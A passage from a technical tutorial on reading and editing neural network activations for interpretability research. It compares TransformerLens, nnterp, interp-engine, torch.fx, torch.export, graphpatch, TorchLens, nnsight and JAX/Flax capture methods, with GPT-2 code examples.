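This code doesn't have to check for tuples or remove handles. The argument `names_filter` limits the cache to one tensor. `prepend_bos=False` stops TransformerLens from putting a beginning-of-text marker before the prompt, which it does by default even for models trained without one. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, it adds the marker because attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting place. With the marker, the saved tensor would be 1 × 11 × 768 and every token would be one position later than in the PyTorch version, a common source of off-by-one errors.

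### What folding and centring do to the values

The tensor in `block6` still differs from the one the PyTorch hook saved, because `HookedTransformer` rewrites the weights by default as it loads them. The changes leave the model's predictions the same, apart from rounding, but alter several activations.

The first change concerns layer normalisation. This step subtracts the mean from a vector x, divides by the root mean square of the result, multiplies each entry by a learned weight w and adds a learned bias b. Call the result of the subtraction and division n(x). A linear layer with weights W and bias B always follows, and the two can be combined:

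(n(x) · diag(w) + b) W + B = n(x) · (diag(w) W) + (bW + B)

`HookedTransformer` stores diag(w)W and bW + B as the weights and bias of the linear layer, which leaves only n(x) for the normalisation module to compute. This step, called folding, helps a researcher find which direction in the residual stream raises the logit for " Paris". The final normalisation rescales each of the 768 entries by its own weight, so the " Paris" column of the original unembedding matrix isn't that direction. After folding, the column includes the rescaling.

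For its second change, `HookedTransformer` centres the weights and biases that write to the residual stream. According to TransformerLens' derivation, every component reading from the stream first applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean, so adding the same number to all 768 entries of a vector has no effect downstream. Centring removes this unused component. A smaller change centres the unembedding matrix, which shifts all 50,257 logits at a position by the same amount. Another moves the bias of the value vectors into the output bias of the attention layer.

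| Change | Values that differ from the original | Values that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Folding layer normalisation | Output of the normalisation modules | Queries, keys, attention patterns, MLP activations |
| Centring writing weights | Residual stream and layer outputs, which lose their mean | Everything computed after the next normalisation |
| Centring the unembedding | Logits | Probabilities and differences between logits |
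| Folding value biases | Value vectors and their weighted averages | Output of the attention layer |

For the running task, subtracting the mean of each token's vector from the PyTorch result should give the numbers in `block6`. The zeroing half of the task isn't affected, since a vector of zeros has a mean of zero.

Some experiments do give different results in the original and folded models. Attention weights sum to one, so a head's value bias b_V adds the same vector, b_V W_O, to the layer's output whatever the input is (W_O is the head's output matrix). Setting the head's value vectors to zero removes this constant in the original model but not in the folded model, where it has moved to the layer's output bias. The TransformerLens notebook ablated one head in the folded model, so it removed only the part of the head's output that depends on the text. Activation patching avoids this problem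 because the constant is the same in both runs, and replacing values with their mean over a dataset avoids it for the same reason.

Centring the unembedding also changes the gradient of a single logit. The logit for " Paris" becomes its original value minus the average logit over the vocabulary, so its gradient shows what raises " Paris" relative to an average token. A probe or SAE trained on centred activations will also receive slightly different inputs when attached to the original model. The processed model isn't wrong, but researchers should state which version produced a result.

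Llama and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean first, so centring would change what these models compute. TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module therefore has options to fold the scale of an RMSNorm while skipping the biases and the centring.

### TransformerBridge

A single implementation lets researchers write an experiment once and run it on any supported model, but someone has to add each new architecture by hand. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, called this the biggest problem with earlier versions. Support for new models lagged behind the field, and any difference from Hugging Face's code could be a bug. Jonah Larson became the library's primary maintainer in February 2026 and released version 3.0 that April. It replaced the single implementation with `TransformerBridge`, designed largely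 by the previous maintainer, Bryce Meyer.

The bridge loads Hugging Face's own model and puts hook points around its parts. An architecture adapter, one file for each model family, lists where the parts are. For GPT-2, it maps `embed` to `transformer.wte`, `blocks` to `transformer.h` and `unembed` to `lm_head`. It also contains rules for values that need rearranging, such as splitting the output of `c_attn` into queries, keys and values with a dimension for the heads. The task needs a new loading call and new hook names:

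```python
from transformer_lens import model_bridge

name = "openai-community/gpt2"
bridge = model_bridge.TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
    name, device="cpu")

logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(
    prompt, names_filter="blocks.6.hook_out", prepend_bos=False)
logits = bridge.run_with_hooks(
    prompt, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.0.hook_out", zero)],
    prepend_bos=False)
```

The bridge keeps the original weights, so `blocks.6.hook_out` should match the PyTorch hook without any correction for the mean.

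Version 2.0 supported about two dozen model families. Version 3.0 started with 48 architectures and 9,000 models, including image-and-text models such as LLaVA and early support for Mamba, which replaces attention with a different mechanism. Each adapter covers a whole family, so the 9,000 figure counts models that the adapters should fit. `check_model_support` returns whether a particular model is supported and, separately, whether anyone has verified it. The proposal for the bridge on the funding platform Manifund had the wider aim of letting people load any PyTorch module, including models that aren't on Hugging Face, by configuring one file.

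Older code may use attribution methods that assume folded weights, which, according to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, give wrong results on the bridge's default, unfolded weights. Calling `bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()` applies the old processing and restores the old hook names, while adding `no_processing=True` restores only the names. The processing overwrites the weights, so undoing it requires reloading the model. A logit lens works with either set of weights if it applies the full final normalisation, including w and b, but code that only divides by the scale needs the folded weights.

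By using Hugging Face's code, TransformerLens also gives up control of it. The bridge can't start a forward pass at a middle layer from a saved activation, as `HookedTransformer` could, because the loop over the layers is inside Hugging Face's `forward`, and changing it from outside would be fragile. The release also dropped options for splitting a model across several GPUs and for limiting the context length, although the current reference lists both again. TransformerLens' *AGENTS.md*, a guide for AI coding agents that contribute to the library, warns that every minor release of transformers can break the adapters.

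The loss of access to the residual stream between attention and the MLP is more subtle. Hugging Face's block still holds this stream in a local variable, so a hook that returns a new tensor at the input of `ln2` should again change only what the MLP receives. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` twice, once as the residual stream after attention and once as the attention output, and these differ by everything the earlier layers wrote to the stream. A user can check which description is right by adding `blocks.6.attn.hook_out` to `blocks.6.hook_in` and comparing the sum with `blocks.6.ln2.hook_in`. If they match, `attn.hook_out` is the attention output.

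Some architectures don't have an exact equivalent for every hook point. DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models compress keys and values together, so they lack the old hook points for the separate inputs to queries, keys and values. In OLMo 2, normalisation comes after attention instead of before it, and the names that normally refer to the stream before normalisation refer to the stream after attention. A script that reads `hook_mlp_in` from several models may therefore compare different quantities.

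Larson plans to remove `HookedTransformer` in the next major version, and its end-to-end tests are already out of regular use. Projects that depend on it still run, but with less protection against new bugs.

### nnterp and interp-engine

Clément Dumas's library nnterp takes a lighter approach. It builds on nnsight, which also runs Hugging Face's models directly. nnterp gives the models' modules common names, so GPT-2's `transformer.h` and Llama's `model.layers` both become `layers`, and GPT-2's `attn` becomes `self_attn`. The original names still work. Renaming doesn't solve the tuple problem, so nnterp adds accessors such as `layers_output[6]`, which always get or set the tensor itself. For the Eiffel Tower task, a researcher reads `model.layers_output[6]` and assigns zeros to `model.layers_output[0]`, and the same two expressions work on Llama.

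The library has far fewer access points than TransformerLens. It covers the inputs and outputs of blocks, attention layers and MLPs, as well as the attention pattern on most models.

| Value in block 6 | HookedTransformer | TransformerBridge | nnterp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the block | `blocks.6.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.6.hook_out` | `layers_output[6]` |
| Attention pattern | `blocks.6.attn.hook_pattern` | `blocks.6.attn.hook_pattern` | `attention_probabilities[6]` |
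| Queries | `blocks.6.attn.hook_q` | `blocks.6.attn.q.hook_out` | None |
| MLP values before the nonlinear function | `blocks.6.mlp.hook_pre` | `blocks.6.mlp.hook_pre` | None |

Dumas lists support for queries, keys, values and intermediate MLP activations as future work. For now, users can access them through nnsight under each model's own names, so they again face the naming differences that nnterp is meant to remove. Access to the attention pattern depends on the name of a variable in Hugging Face's source code and can break when that name changes. Attention access was still incomplete for four of the 26 model classes that Dumas tested, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS.

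Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring the features inside language models, built interp-engine for speed. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes 34 standard hook points that users can read and write during generation, for architectures from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. They include points for models that carry several residual streams in parallel. By default, interp-engine runs models in vLLM, the serving engine from the first section. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's library on the large model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The project also publishes diagrams that show where each point is in a given architecture and how the architecture derives its value. The double entry for `attn.hook_out` lacks this information.

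vLLM has its own code for every model family. In that respect interp-engine resembles `HookedTransformer` more than the bridge or nnterp, because the model it runs is a separate implementation that could differ from the original.

### How a tool can return wrong values

Errors in a reimplementation rarely cause a crash. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, for example, version 2.8.1 corrected Llama 3.1's rotary base, a constant that sets how fast the rotation of queries and keys changes with position. A wrong base distorts the attention scores between tokens at different positions, but every tensor keeps its shape and the model can still produce text. Version 2.9.0 fixed strange outputs from the Bloom models that occurred only when the model cached the keys and values of earlier tokens, and version 2.15.1 made another fix to Llama's rotation. Anyone who had used earlier versions to study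 these models had studied a slightly different network.

Adapters can contain similar mistakes, because the bridge does more than attach hooks. It builds the attention pattern from the scores itself, so that users can edit it, and it has its own components for gated MLPs and rotary embeddings. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* is a guide to finding these errors. Some of its entries are:

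| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values match the original, attention output doesn't | Wrong number of key and value heads |
| Embeddings and first layer are off | Missing scaling of the embeddings, as in Gemma |
| First MLP is off but its gate matches | Adapter treats a gated MLP as an ordinary one |
| Attention concentrates on a single token | Missing limit on the size of attention scores |
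| Very small errors at each normalisation | Wrong name for the constant that prevents division by zero |

The recommended method is to compare the hook points with Hugging Face's outputs from the embeddings upwards and find the first place where they differ. The guide pairs each block's output with the next entry of `hidden_states`, but the last entry is already normalised, so GPT-2's final block will appear wrong even when it is correct.

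### Checking against the original model

Two correct implementations of a model still won't agree to the last digit, because computers round, and the result depends on the order of the operations. A test therefore needs a tolerance. The TransformerLens guide gives these figures for the largest absolute difference between the bridge and Hugging Face in one forward pass:

| Number format and attention code | Expected difference |
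|---|---|
| 32-bit, slower ("eager") attention | Usually below 0.00005; suspicious from 0.0001 |
| 32-bit, PyTorch's fast attention | Below 0.0005 |
| 16-bit (bfloat16), eager attention | Below 0.01 |

A small bug can produce a difference within these limits, particularly at 16 bits. The guide suggests repeating the comparison with 64-bit numbers, which have 29 more binary digits of precision than 32-bit ones. A difference caused by rounding should then shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, while one caused by a bug will stay the same. The test takes little compute on a model the size of GPT-2 small, and contributors to the library are not allowed to attribute a difference to rounding without evidence of this kind.

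For the running task, a user can check both the logits and the activation of interest:

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM

hf = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "gpt2", dtype=torch.float32, attn_implementation="eager").eval()
ids = bridge.to_tokens(prompt, prepend_bos=False)

with torch.no_grad():
    ref = hf(ids, output_hidden_states=True)
    logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(ids)

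print((logits - ref.logits).abs().max())
print((cache["blocks.6.hook_out"] - ref.hidden_states[7]).abs().max())
```

Absolute tolerances suit logits better than the residual stream, where individual entries can be very large. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers around 3,000 are 0.00024 apart. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.component_benchmark module* compares embeddings, attention layers, MLPs and other parts one by one, using both an absolute tolerance and a relative tolerance of 0.0001.

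TransformerLens' full test suite, described in the *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module*, runs in phases. It compares the bridge first with Hugging Face, then with `HookedTransformer` on unprocessed weights, and then with `HookedTransformer` after both have folded and centred their weights. This order helps locate faults, because a model that passes the first two phases but fails the third probably has a problem in its weight processing. In a later phase, another language model, GPT-2 Medium, scores the quality of generated text, which can reveal a badly broken model but would miss many small errors. The suite doesn't cover Mamba. According to the project's README (TransformerLens), the Mamba adapters' forward pass matches Hugging Face's bit for bit, and 81 separate tests cover these adapters.

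Mixture-of-experts models are harder to test. In each layer, they send every token to a few of many small networks, called experts, chosen by score. If two scores are nearly equal, a rounding difference can change the choice, which abruptly changes the output. In tests of the Mixtral model at half precision, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a standard deviation of about 0.002 for the absolute error of the logits. It recommends higher precision or unprocessed weights. Folding is mathematically exact, but it changes the rounding and so can send a token to a different expert.

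nnterp runs its checks every time a user loads a model. They test whether outputs have the expected shapes, whether attention weights sum to one, whether interventions affect the output and whether skipping layers leaves the order of cause and effect intact. Dumas says these checks caught the change in transformers 4.54 on the day it came out. nnterp has less need to compare logits, since the model it runs is the reference, and its main risk is attaching a name to the wrong module. Shape checks can't rule this out. The residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output have the same shape, and an edit to any of them affects the prediction. Dumas accepts this limit and describes the tests as sanity checks.

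In the other tools too, matching logits show that the forward pass is right, but a hook point can still have a misleading name. Comparing activations with those of the original model solves part of this problem, although most activations can be compared only by putting a hook on the original module.

Lin's team compared interp-engine with Hugging Face and other interpretability tools on more than 50 models, and plans to repeat the comparisons periodically. The team found several incorrect outputs in other tools and helped to fix them. The announcement doesn't name the tools, describe the errors or give tolerances, so readers can't tell from it which published results the errors might affect. The validation scripts are in the project's public repository, and researchers can run them on the model they intend to study.

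## Reaching operations inside a module by tracing the graph

Hooks can't reach what a module computes between calls to its submodules, and the hook points that TransformerLens adds there take separate work for each architecture. A tool can instead use the computational graph, which lists every operation in the network and the tensors that pass between operations. Older frameworks built this graph before running anything, but in PyTorch a tool has to recover it.

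### When the network was a graph

Theano and the first version of TensorFlow separated building a network from running it. Calling `tf.matmul(a, b)` added a node to a graph and returned a reference to the node's future output, without multiplying anything yet. To run the network, the program gave the runtime some inputs and a list of the tensors to return. According to *TensorFlow* (2016), a white paper on the system, a program could "fetch" (retrieve) the data on any edge of the graph and "feed" (insert) its own data on any edge.

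The Eiffel Tower task therefore takes two lines, if `h0` and `h6` refer to the outputs of blocks 0 and 6 and `zeros` is a 1 × 10 × 768 array:

```python
block6, out = sess.run([h6, logits], feed_dict={tokens: ids})
out = sess.run(logits, feed_dict={tokens: ids, h0: zeros})
```

The runtime replaces the fed edge with a node that supplies the new value. It then works backwards from the requested outputs to find the operations it needs, so the second line skips the embedding lookup and all of block 0. A fed value also reaches every operation that uses the tensor. Feeding the residual stream halfway through a block would therefore change both the MLP's input and the addition after it. A pre-hook on `ln_2` can't change both by returning a new tensor. Another 2016 paper, also titled *TensorFlow*, credits much of the system's flexibility to the ability to run parts of a graph.

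The disadvantage was that users had to write a program that built another program. Reed, DeVito and colleagues (2021) point out in *Torch.fx* that this meant leaving Python for a separate language and runtime, where ordinary debuggers such as pdb were no use. Loops and conditions were also awkward to express.

PyTorch's eager execution runs each operation as soon as Python reaches it, so you can print a tensor's values or use them in an ordinary `if` statement. But no description of the whole network exists before the run, since PyTorch builds even the graph for the backward pass as the operations execute. This is also a problem for quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to make a model faster. Quantization requires knowing the typical range of intermediate values, such as the result of an addition, and Reed and colleagues note that eager mode generally gives no access to these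 values.

### A layer with a hidden attention pattern

This small attention layer computes a pattern that never leaves `forward`:

```python
import torch
from torch import nn

class TinyAttention(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.q, self.k = nn.Linear(8, 8), nn.Linear(8, 8)
        self.v, self.out = nn.Linear(8, 8), nn.Linear(8, 8)

    def forward(self, x):
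        scores = self.q(x) @ self.k(x).transpose(-2, -1) / 8 ** 0.5
        pattern = torch.softmax(scores, dim=-1)
        return self.out(pattern @ self.v(x))

layer = TinyAttention().eval()
x = torch.randn(1, 10, 8)
```

Module hooks can get the queries, keys and values from the first three linear layers, and a pre-hook on `out` gets the averaged values, but no module hook receives `pattern`. A researcher could recompute `pattern` from the queries and keys, and could imitate an edit to it by overwriting the input to `out`, but this would require duplicating the attention code inside a hook.

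### Symbolic tracing with torch.fx

PyTorch's library torch.fx recovers a graph by running `forward` on a stand-in for the input. The stand-in is a `Proxy`, an object that contains no numbers. Whenever the code applies an operation to a proxy, torch.fx adds a node to the graph and returns a new proxy for the result. Calling `torch.fx.symbolic_trace(layer)` gives this graph:

| Node | Kind | Operation | Inputs |
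|---|---|---|---|
| `x` | `placeholder` | Input of the layer | |
| `q` | `call_module` | `q` | `x` |
| `k` | `call_module` | `k` | `x` |
| `transpose` | `call_method` | `transpose` | `k`, −2, −1 |
| `matmul` | `call_function` | Matrix product | `q`, `transpose` |
| `truediv` | `call_function` | Division | `matmul`, 2.828 |
| `softmax` | `call_function` | `torch.softmax` | `truediv` |
| `v` | `call_module` | `v` | `x` |
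| `matmul_1` | `call_function` | Matrix product | `softmax`, `v` |
| `out` | `call_module` | `out` | `matmul_1` |
| `output` | `output` | Result of the layer | `out` |

The attention pattern is now the output of a named node. An intervention goes between `softmax` and `matmul_1`, the only node that uses the pattern. The following code saves the pattern and replaces it with one in which every token attends equally to all tokens:

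```python
import torch.fx

saved = {}

def edit(pattern):
    saved["pattern"] = pattern.detach().clone()
    return torch.full_like(pattern, 1 / pattern.shape[-1])

traced = torch.fx.symbolic_trace(layer)
node = next(n for n in traced.graph.nodes if n.target == torch.softmax)
with traced.graph.inserting_after(node):
    new = traced.graph.call_function(edit, args=(node,))
node.replace_all_uses_with(new)
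new.args = (node,)
traced.recompile()
result = traced(x)
```

`replace_all_uses_with` redirects every node that used the original pattern, including the new node itself, so the next line restores the new node's input. `recompile` then turns the graph back into Python code and installs it as the `forward` method of `traced`, leaving `layer` unchanged. If the edit worked, the rows of `result` are identical up to rounding, because each token now receives the same average of the value vectors.

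A program can read every value without editing the graph by using the `Interpreter` class described in PyTorch's *torch.fx*. `Interpreter` runs the nodes one at a time, and a subclass can store each result.

Tracing with torch.fx fails mainly on branches that depend on the data. If `forward` contained `if x.sum() > 0:`, torch.fx would stop with a `TraceError`, because a proxy has no value to compare with zero. An older PyTorch function, `torch.jit.trace`, runs the model on a real example instead. It would record only the branch that example took and raise no error, which is worse for a researcher who later uses different inputs.

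Tracing can handle loops and conditions that depend only on the model's settings. A loop over GPT-2's 12 blocks becomes 12 sequences of nodes. Reed and colleagues left control flow out of the graph because most networks don't need it and it makes every later edit harder to write correctly. torch.fx produces 445 operations for the image network ResNet-50, compared with 860 from `torch.jit.trace` and 2,614 from `torch.jit.script`, which does represent control flow.

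Some tracing failures raise no error. If `forward` calls `torch.rand`, the trace contains one fixed random value. If `forward` calls the dropout function with `training=self.training`, the trace keeps the value that setting had during tracing. PyTorch's documentation shows a model traced in training mode that still drops values at random after a call to `eval()`, and all 15 numbers in its output are different from those expected. Researchers should therefore call `eval()` before tracing and compare the traced model with the original on several inputs.

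By default, torch.fx also keeps PyTorch's own modules as single nodes. This is convenient for linear layers, but it turns `nn.MultiheadAttention` into one node with the attention pattern hidden inside. torch.fx replaces modules written by the model's developers with their contents. If GPT-2 were traced this way, the new `forward` would never call `transformer.h.6`, and a hook registered on that block afterwards would never run. A custom tracer can change which modules stay whole.

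### Capture with torch.export and torch.compile

PyTorch's newer function `torch.export` takes a model and example inputs and returns a graph of basic PyTorch operators. PyTorch's *torch.export Programming Model* (2024) describes two modes and recommends non-strict mode. This mode runs the code in the normal Python interpreter with fake tensors that have a shape and a number format but no data. Because the shapes are known, code such as `if x.shape[1] > 5` works, and `torch.export` records the condition under which the graph is valid.

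For `TinyAttention`, the exported graph also has a softmax node, and the program can edit it in much the same way after converting the result back to a module. By default, export fixes input shapes, so a graph exported with ten tokens accepts only ten-token inputs unless the user declares the length as variable. Export also turns ordinary Python numbers into constants. If a model computes `x + (y + 7)` and the example sets `y` to 3, the graph contains only `x + 10`.

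Branches that depend on data still raise an error. The developer can replace the `if` with `torch.cond`, which puts both branches in the graph, but this means changing the model's code.

`torch.compile`, which compiles models to make them faster, handles such code differently. Its capture component, TorchDynamo, analyses Python bytecode, the low-level instructions that Python produces from source code. When TorchDynamo reaches code it can't capture, it ends the current graph, leaves that code to ordinary Python and then starts a new graph. PyTorch's *torch export nightly tutorial* explains that `torch.export` can't fall back on Python in this way, because doing so would defeat the purpose of an exported model.

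A model with a data-dependent `if` therefore becomes several graphs. According to PyTorch's *Nested Graph Breaks* (2025), a graph break inside a nested function can be repeated in the functions that called it. Attention code usually sits several calls deep, so a single unsupported line there can split a model into many graphs.

graphpatch, a library for activation patching, uses `torch.compile` to extract graphs and then lets users edit any tensor in them by name. One example in its documentation zeroes a tensor called `transformer.h_17.mlp.act.mul_3`. To know what this is, a user has to compare the graph with the formula for GPT-2's version of GELU:

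0.5 · x · (1 + tanh(√(2/π) · (x + 0.044715 · x³)))

Python performs four multiplications here, not counting the power, and numbers them from zero. The last one, `mul_3`, produces the function's output, so an ordinary hook on `act` could reach it too. Hooks can't reach `mul_2`, the input to tanh. Graph tools give access to many more values than hooks, but the names they generate are not very informative.

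graphpatch builds a separate graph for each submodule, and treats repeated calls to one module as separate places. This avoids the problem with ResNet-18's reused ReLU module, where a hook edits both calls. When a submodule doesn't compile, graphpatch's *Notes on compilation* explains, the library falls back to a wrapper that exposes only its inputs, outputs, parameters and buffers (stored tensors that training doesn't update). By default it does so without a warning. Setting `error_on_compilation_failure` turns the fallback into an error. Version 0.2.3 also doesn't support the cache of keys and values in Hugging Face's models, so generating text with full access requires the model to process the whole sequence again for every new token.

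### Logging every operation with TorchLens

TorchLens runs a model on real data and logs each operation, rather than trying to predict what the model will do. JohnMark Taylor and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, two neuroscientists at Columbia University, developed it partly to compare the internal representations of many networks with those of brains. They explain in *Extracting and visualizing hidden activations and computational graphs of PyTorch models* (2023) that hooks make this hard because access depends on choices that don't affect the computation, such as whether the developer wrote a ReLU as a module or a function call.

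Before the forward pass, TorchLens wraps every PyTorch function that returns a tensor. The wrapper calls the original function, records its inputs and output, and attaches an identifier called a barcode to the output. When a later function receives that tensor, TorchLens looks up the barcode and adds a connection between the two operations. Hooks on the modules record which module each operation belongs to. After the pass, TorchLens restores the original functions and removes operations that have no connection to the input or output.

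For the small attention layer, two lines are enough:

```python
import torchlens as tl

log = tl.log_forward_pass(layer, x)
pattern = log["softmax_1"].activation
```

The name refers to the first softmax in the model. TorchLens uses the same naming scheme for every model and also accepts module names. If the code contains a data-dependent `if`, the log includes only the branch that ran, so the graph can differ from one input to the next. TorchLens locates such conditions heuristically, by looking for a single true-or-false value that no later operation uses.

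A logging tool could easily save the wrong numbers in a tensor of the right shape, so TorchLens can check its own results. Taylor and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *TorchLens*, describe the procedure:

1. Start with the model's known output and find the operation that produced it.
2. Run that operation again on the saved inputs and check that it gives the same output.
3. Replace the saved inputs with random values and check that the output changes, except where it shouldn't, such as when the operation multiplies by zero.
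4. Repeat the test for the operations that produced those inputs, and continue back to the start of the model.

The last step can catch errors that the earlier ones miss. Suppose TorchLens had made the in-place mistake from the section on hooks and saved the output of ResNet-18's `bn1` after a ReLU had overwritten its negative values. Rerunning the ReLU on these values would give the right output, because a second ReLU changes nothing, and the random values would change the output as expected. The error would appear only at the next step back, where rerunning the normalisation would produce negative numbers that the saved tensor lacks. The full check needs every intermediate tensor in memory at once, which limits its use on large models.

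Taylor and Kriegeskorte ran the check on all image and video models in the TorchVision library, more than 700 models from the image library TIMM, the brain-inspired CORNet models, all models in TorchAudio, and the language models BERT and GPT-2. Their short conference paper, also titled *TorchLens* (2023), gives a total of over 800 models. These results are strong evidence for image networks but little evidence for current language models with features such as mixtures of experts, because the check covered only two older language models. The check is automatic, however, so researchers can run it on the model they want to study.

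In 2023, TorchLens could only read activations, and the developers mentioned interventions as a future possibility. TorchLens has supported them since version 2.0. With `model`, `tok` and `ids` from the section on hooks, the Eiffel Tower task looks roughly like this:

```python
model.config.use_cache = False
clean = tl.log_forward_pass(
    model, ids["input_ids"], vis_opt="none", intervention_ready=True)
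block6 = clean["transformer.h.6"].activation

edited = clean.fork("zero_block_0")
site = clean["transformer.h.0"].layer_label
edited.attach_hooks(tl.label(site), tl.zero_ablate())
edited.replay()
print(tok.decode(edited["output_1"].activation[0, -1].argmax()))
```

`fork` creates a second version of the log, and `replay` applies the edit using the operations already recorded. This works for GPT-2, but in a model with data-dependent branches, the edit might change which branch runs. For those models, TorchLens has `rerun`, which executes the model again.

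### Rewriting the source of a forward method

The package nnsight can also reach inside a module through a feature called `source`. Instead of recording a graph, this approach takes the text of the `forward` method and puts a wrapper around each function call. For the softmax in `TinyAttention`, the change amounts to this:

```python
# original
pattern = torch.softmax(scores, dim=-1)
# rewritten
pattern = intercept("torch_softmax_0", torch.softmax)(scores, dim=-1)
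```

The wrapper gives the researcher's code the inputs and output of the call, and `forward` continues with whatever value comes back. In effect, each function call gets its own hook. With nnsight, reading and replacing the pattern takes a few lines:

```python
from nnsight import NNsight

net = NNsight(nn.Sequential(layer))
with net.trace(x):
    softmax = net[0].source.torch_softmax_0
    pattern = softmax.output.save()
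    softmax.output = torch.full_like(pattern, 1 / pattern.shape[-1])
    result = net.output.save()
```

A later section explains how nnsight runs the code in the `with` block. Printing `net[0].source` shows the method's code and the names of the calls.

Ordinary Python still runs the method, so data-dependent branches work, although a call in a branch that doesn't run has no value to read. The method must have Python source code, so this approach can't reach operations inside a function written in C++. The names also come from the source code and can change when its developers rename something. This is the weakness of nnterp's access to attention patterns, which relies on this feature.

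A rewrite that wraps only calls also misses operators such as `+` and `@`. GPT-2's block computes the residual stream between attention and the MLP with a plus sign, so the addition gets no access point. The researcher can still read the sum as the input to `ln_2`, but replacing that input has the same limitation as a pre-hook.

A user can also write the modified method by hand. easyroutine's *Module Wrapper* describes how the library keeps a copy of each supported model's attention code, with a hook added to read attention patterns. Automatic rewriting avoids these copies and always works from the installed version of the code.

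### How the methods compare

| Method | Values it can reach | Data-dependent branches | Editing | What it keeps in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module hooks | Inputs and outputs of modules | Work | Yes | Values the hook saves |
| torch.fx | Operations outside modules kept whole | Error | Yes, by inserting nodes | Values the inserted nodes save |
| torch.export | All operators in the exported graph | Error unless rewritten with `torch.cond` | Yes, by inserting nodes | Values the inserted nodes save |
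| graphpatch | All operations in submodules that compile | May reduce access to inputs and outputs | Yes | Values the user records |
| TorchLens | All tensor operations that ran | Logs the branch taken | Yes, since version 2.0 | Every result by default |
| nnsight's `source` | Calls in the Python code | Work | Yes | Values the user saves |

Memory is the main practical difference for a long text. At 1,024 tokens, GPT-2's attention patterns take about 600 MB at four bytes per number. In the slower attention code, multiplying queries by keys, scaling the scores, masking them and applying the softmax each produce that much data. A complete log would use about 2.4 GB for these four steps alone, even if the researcher wanted a single pattern. TorchLens can save selected operations or write results to disk during the run. Its lighter recorder, `fastlog`, keeps only operations that meet a given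 condition and doesn't build the full graph.

None of the methods can divide a single PyTorch operation into smaller steps. If `TinyAttention` used PyTorch's fast attention function instead of separate matrix products and a softmax, a graph or log would show one attention operation without the attention pattern. Compiling a model can also make its operations inaccessible to these tools. TorchLens, for instance, doesn't work on models already processed by `torch.compile` or `torch.export`, because their operations no longer run as ordinary Python.

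Rewriting the source is usually the easiest way to reach one or two values inside a Hugging Face model, because it leaves the rest of the model unchanged and handles ordinary Python. TorchLens is more useful for exploring an unfamiliar architecture, since it can draw the whole graph and show where each tensor comes from. `torch.fx` and `torch.export` require more preparation and are best suited to models with a fixed structure and edits that a researcher wants to apply many times.

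## Access in JAX, where models are pure functions

Google and many other groups build models in JAX, a library for numerical computing. In JAX, a model is a Python function, and developers apply transformations to it. For example, `jax.jit` compiles the function, `jax.grad` turns it into one that computes gradients, and `jax.vmap` applies it to a whole batch. JAX's *The Sharp Bits*, a guide to common mistakes, explains that these transformations are designed only for pure functions, which receive all their data as arguments and return all their results. A PyTorch-style hook that saves an activation breaks this rule because the activation leaves the model without being one of its return values.

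### Why a saving hook fails

The `append` line in this function does what a reading hook would do:

```python
import jax
import jax.numpy as jnp

saved = []

@jax.jit
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    saved.append(y)
    return y * 2

f(3.0)
f(4.0)
print(len(saved))    # 1
saved[0] + 1         # UnexpectedTracerError
```

On the first call, JAX runs the Python code with a tracer in place of `x`. A tracer has a shape and a data type but no values. JAX records the operations applied to it, compiles them and runs the compiled program on the real number. The second call has an argument of the same type, so JAX reuses the compiled program and the `append` line does not run again. The list therefore contains one tracer and no numbers.

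According to JAX's *Errors*, the error appears only when the program uses the leaked tracer, possibly far from the line that saved it. The debugging tool `jax.checking_leaks()` raises the error as soon as the transformed function returns, but it slows the program and can give false alarms.

Hooks that edit activations can fail without raising an error. In one of JAX's examples, a compiled function adds a global variable `g` to its input. `g` changes from 0 to 10 between two calls, but the second call still adds 0 because the compiled function contains the old value. A researcher who stored a steering vector's strength in a global variable could try five strengths and measure the effect of the first one each time.

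Without any transformation, JAX runs each operation immediately and the hook works. This is enough for a quick look at a small model, but it is slow. `jax.grad` and `jax.vmap` also use tracers.

### Getting values out of a compiled function

The standard solution is to return the activation as an extra output, here with `return y * 2, y`. Every function between the layer and the top of the model must then pass the value up, which is tedious in a deep network.

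JAX now also has mutable arrays, called Refs, that compiled code can write to:

```python
box = jax.new_ref(jnp.zeros(()))

@jax.jit
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    box[...] = y
    return y * 2

f(3.0)
print(box[...])      # 4.0
```

This is close to an ordinary saving hook, except that the program must first create the Ref with the right shape. JAX's *Ref* lists further restrictions. `jax.vmap` doesn't work on a function that writes to a Ref created outside it unless the function receives the Ref as an argument, and activation checkpointing doesn't work on such functions at all. When computing gradients, the program has to wrap the saved value in `stop_gradient`.

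Another option is a host callback. The line `jax.debug.callback(saved.append, y)` becomes part of the compiled program, which calls `saved.append` with the actual value of `y` on every run. `jax.pure_callback` also returns a value to the model, so it can replace an activation. The user has to declare the shape of that value, and JAX can't differentiate through the call without a hand-written rule. Callbacks are slow for large activations because each one copies the tensor to the computer's main memory and waits for Python.

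### Capture and interceptors in Flax

Flax is a widely used library for building neural networks in JAX. It collects the extra outputs automatically, so the layers in between don't have to pass them on. In Linen, its older interface, a developer writes `self.sow('intermediates', 'name', value)` inside a layer. The value goes into a separate collection, which the model returns if the caller asks for it:

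```python
y, state = model.apply(variables, tokens,
    capture_intermediates=True, mutable=["intermediates"])
```

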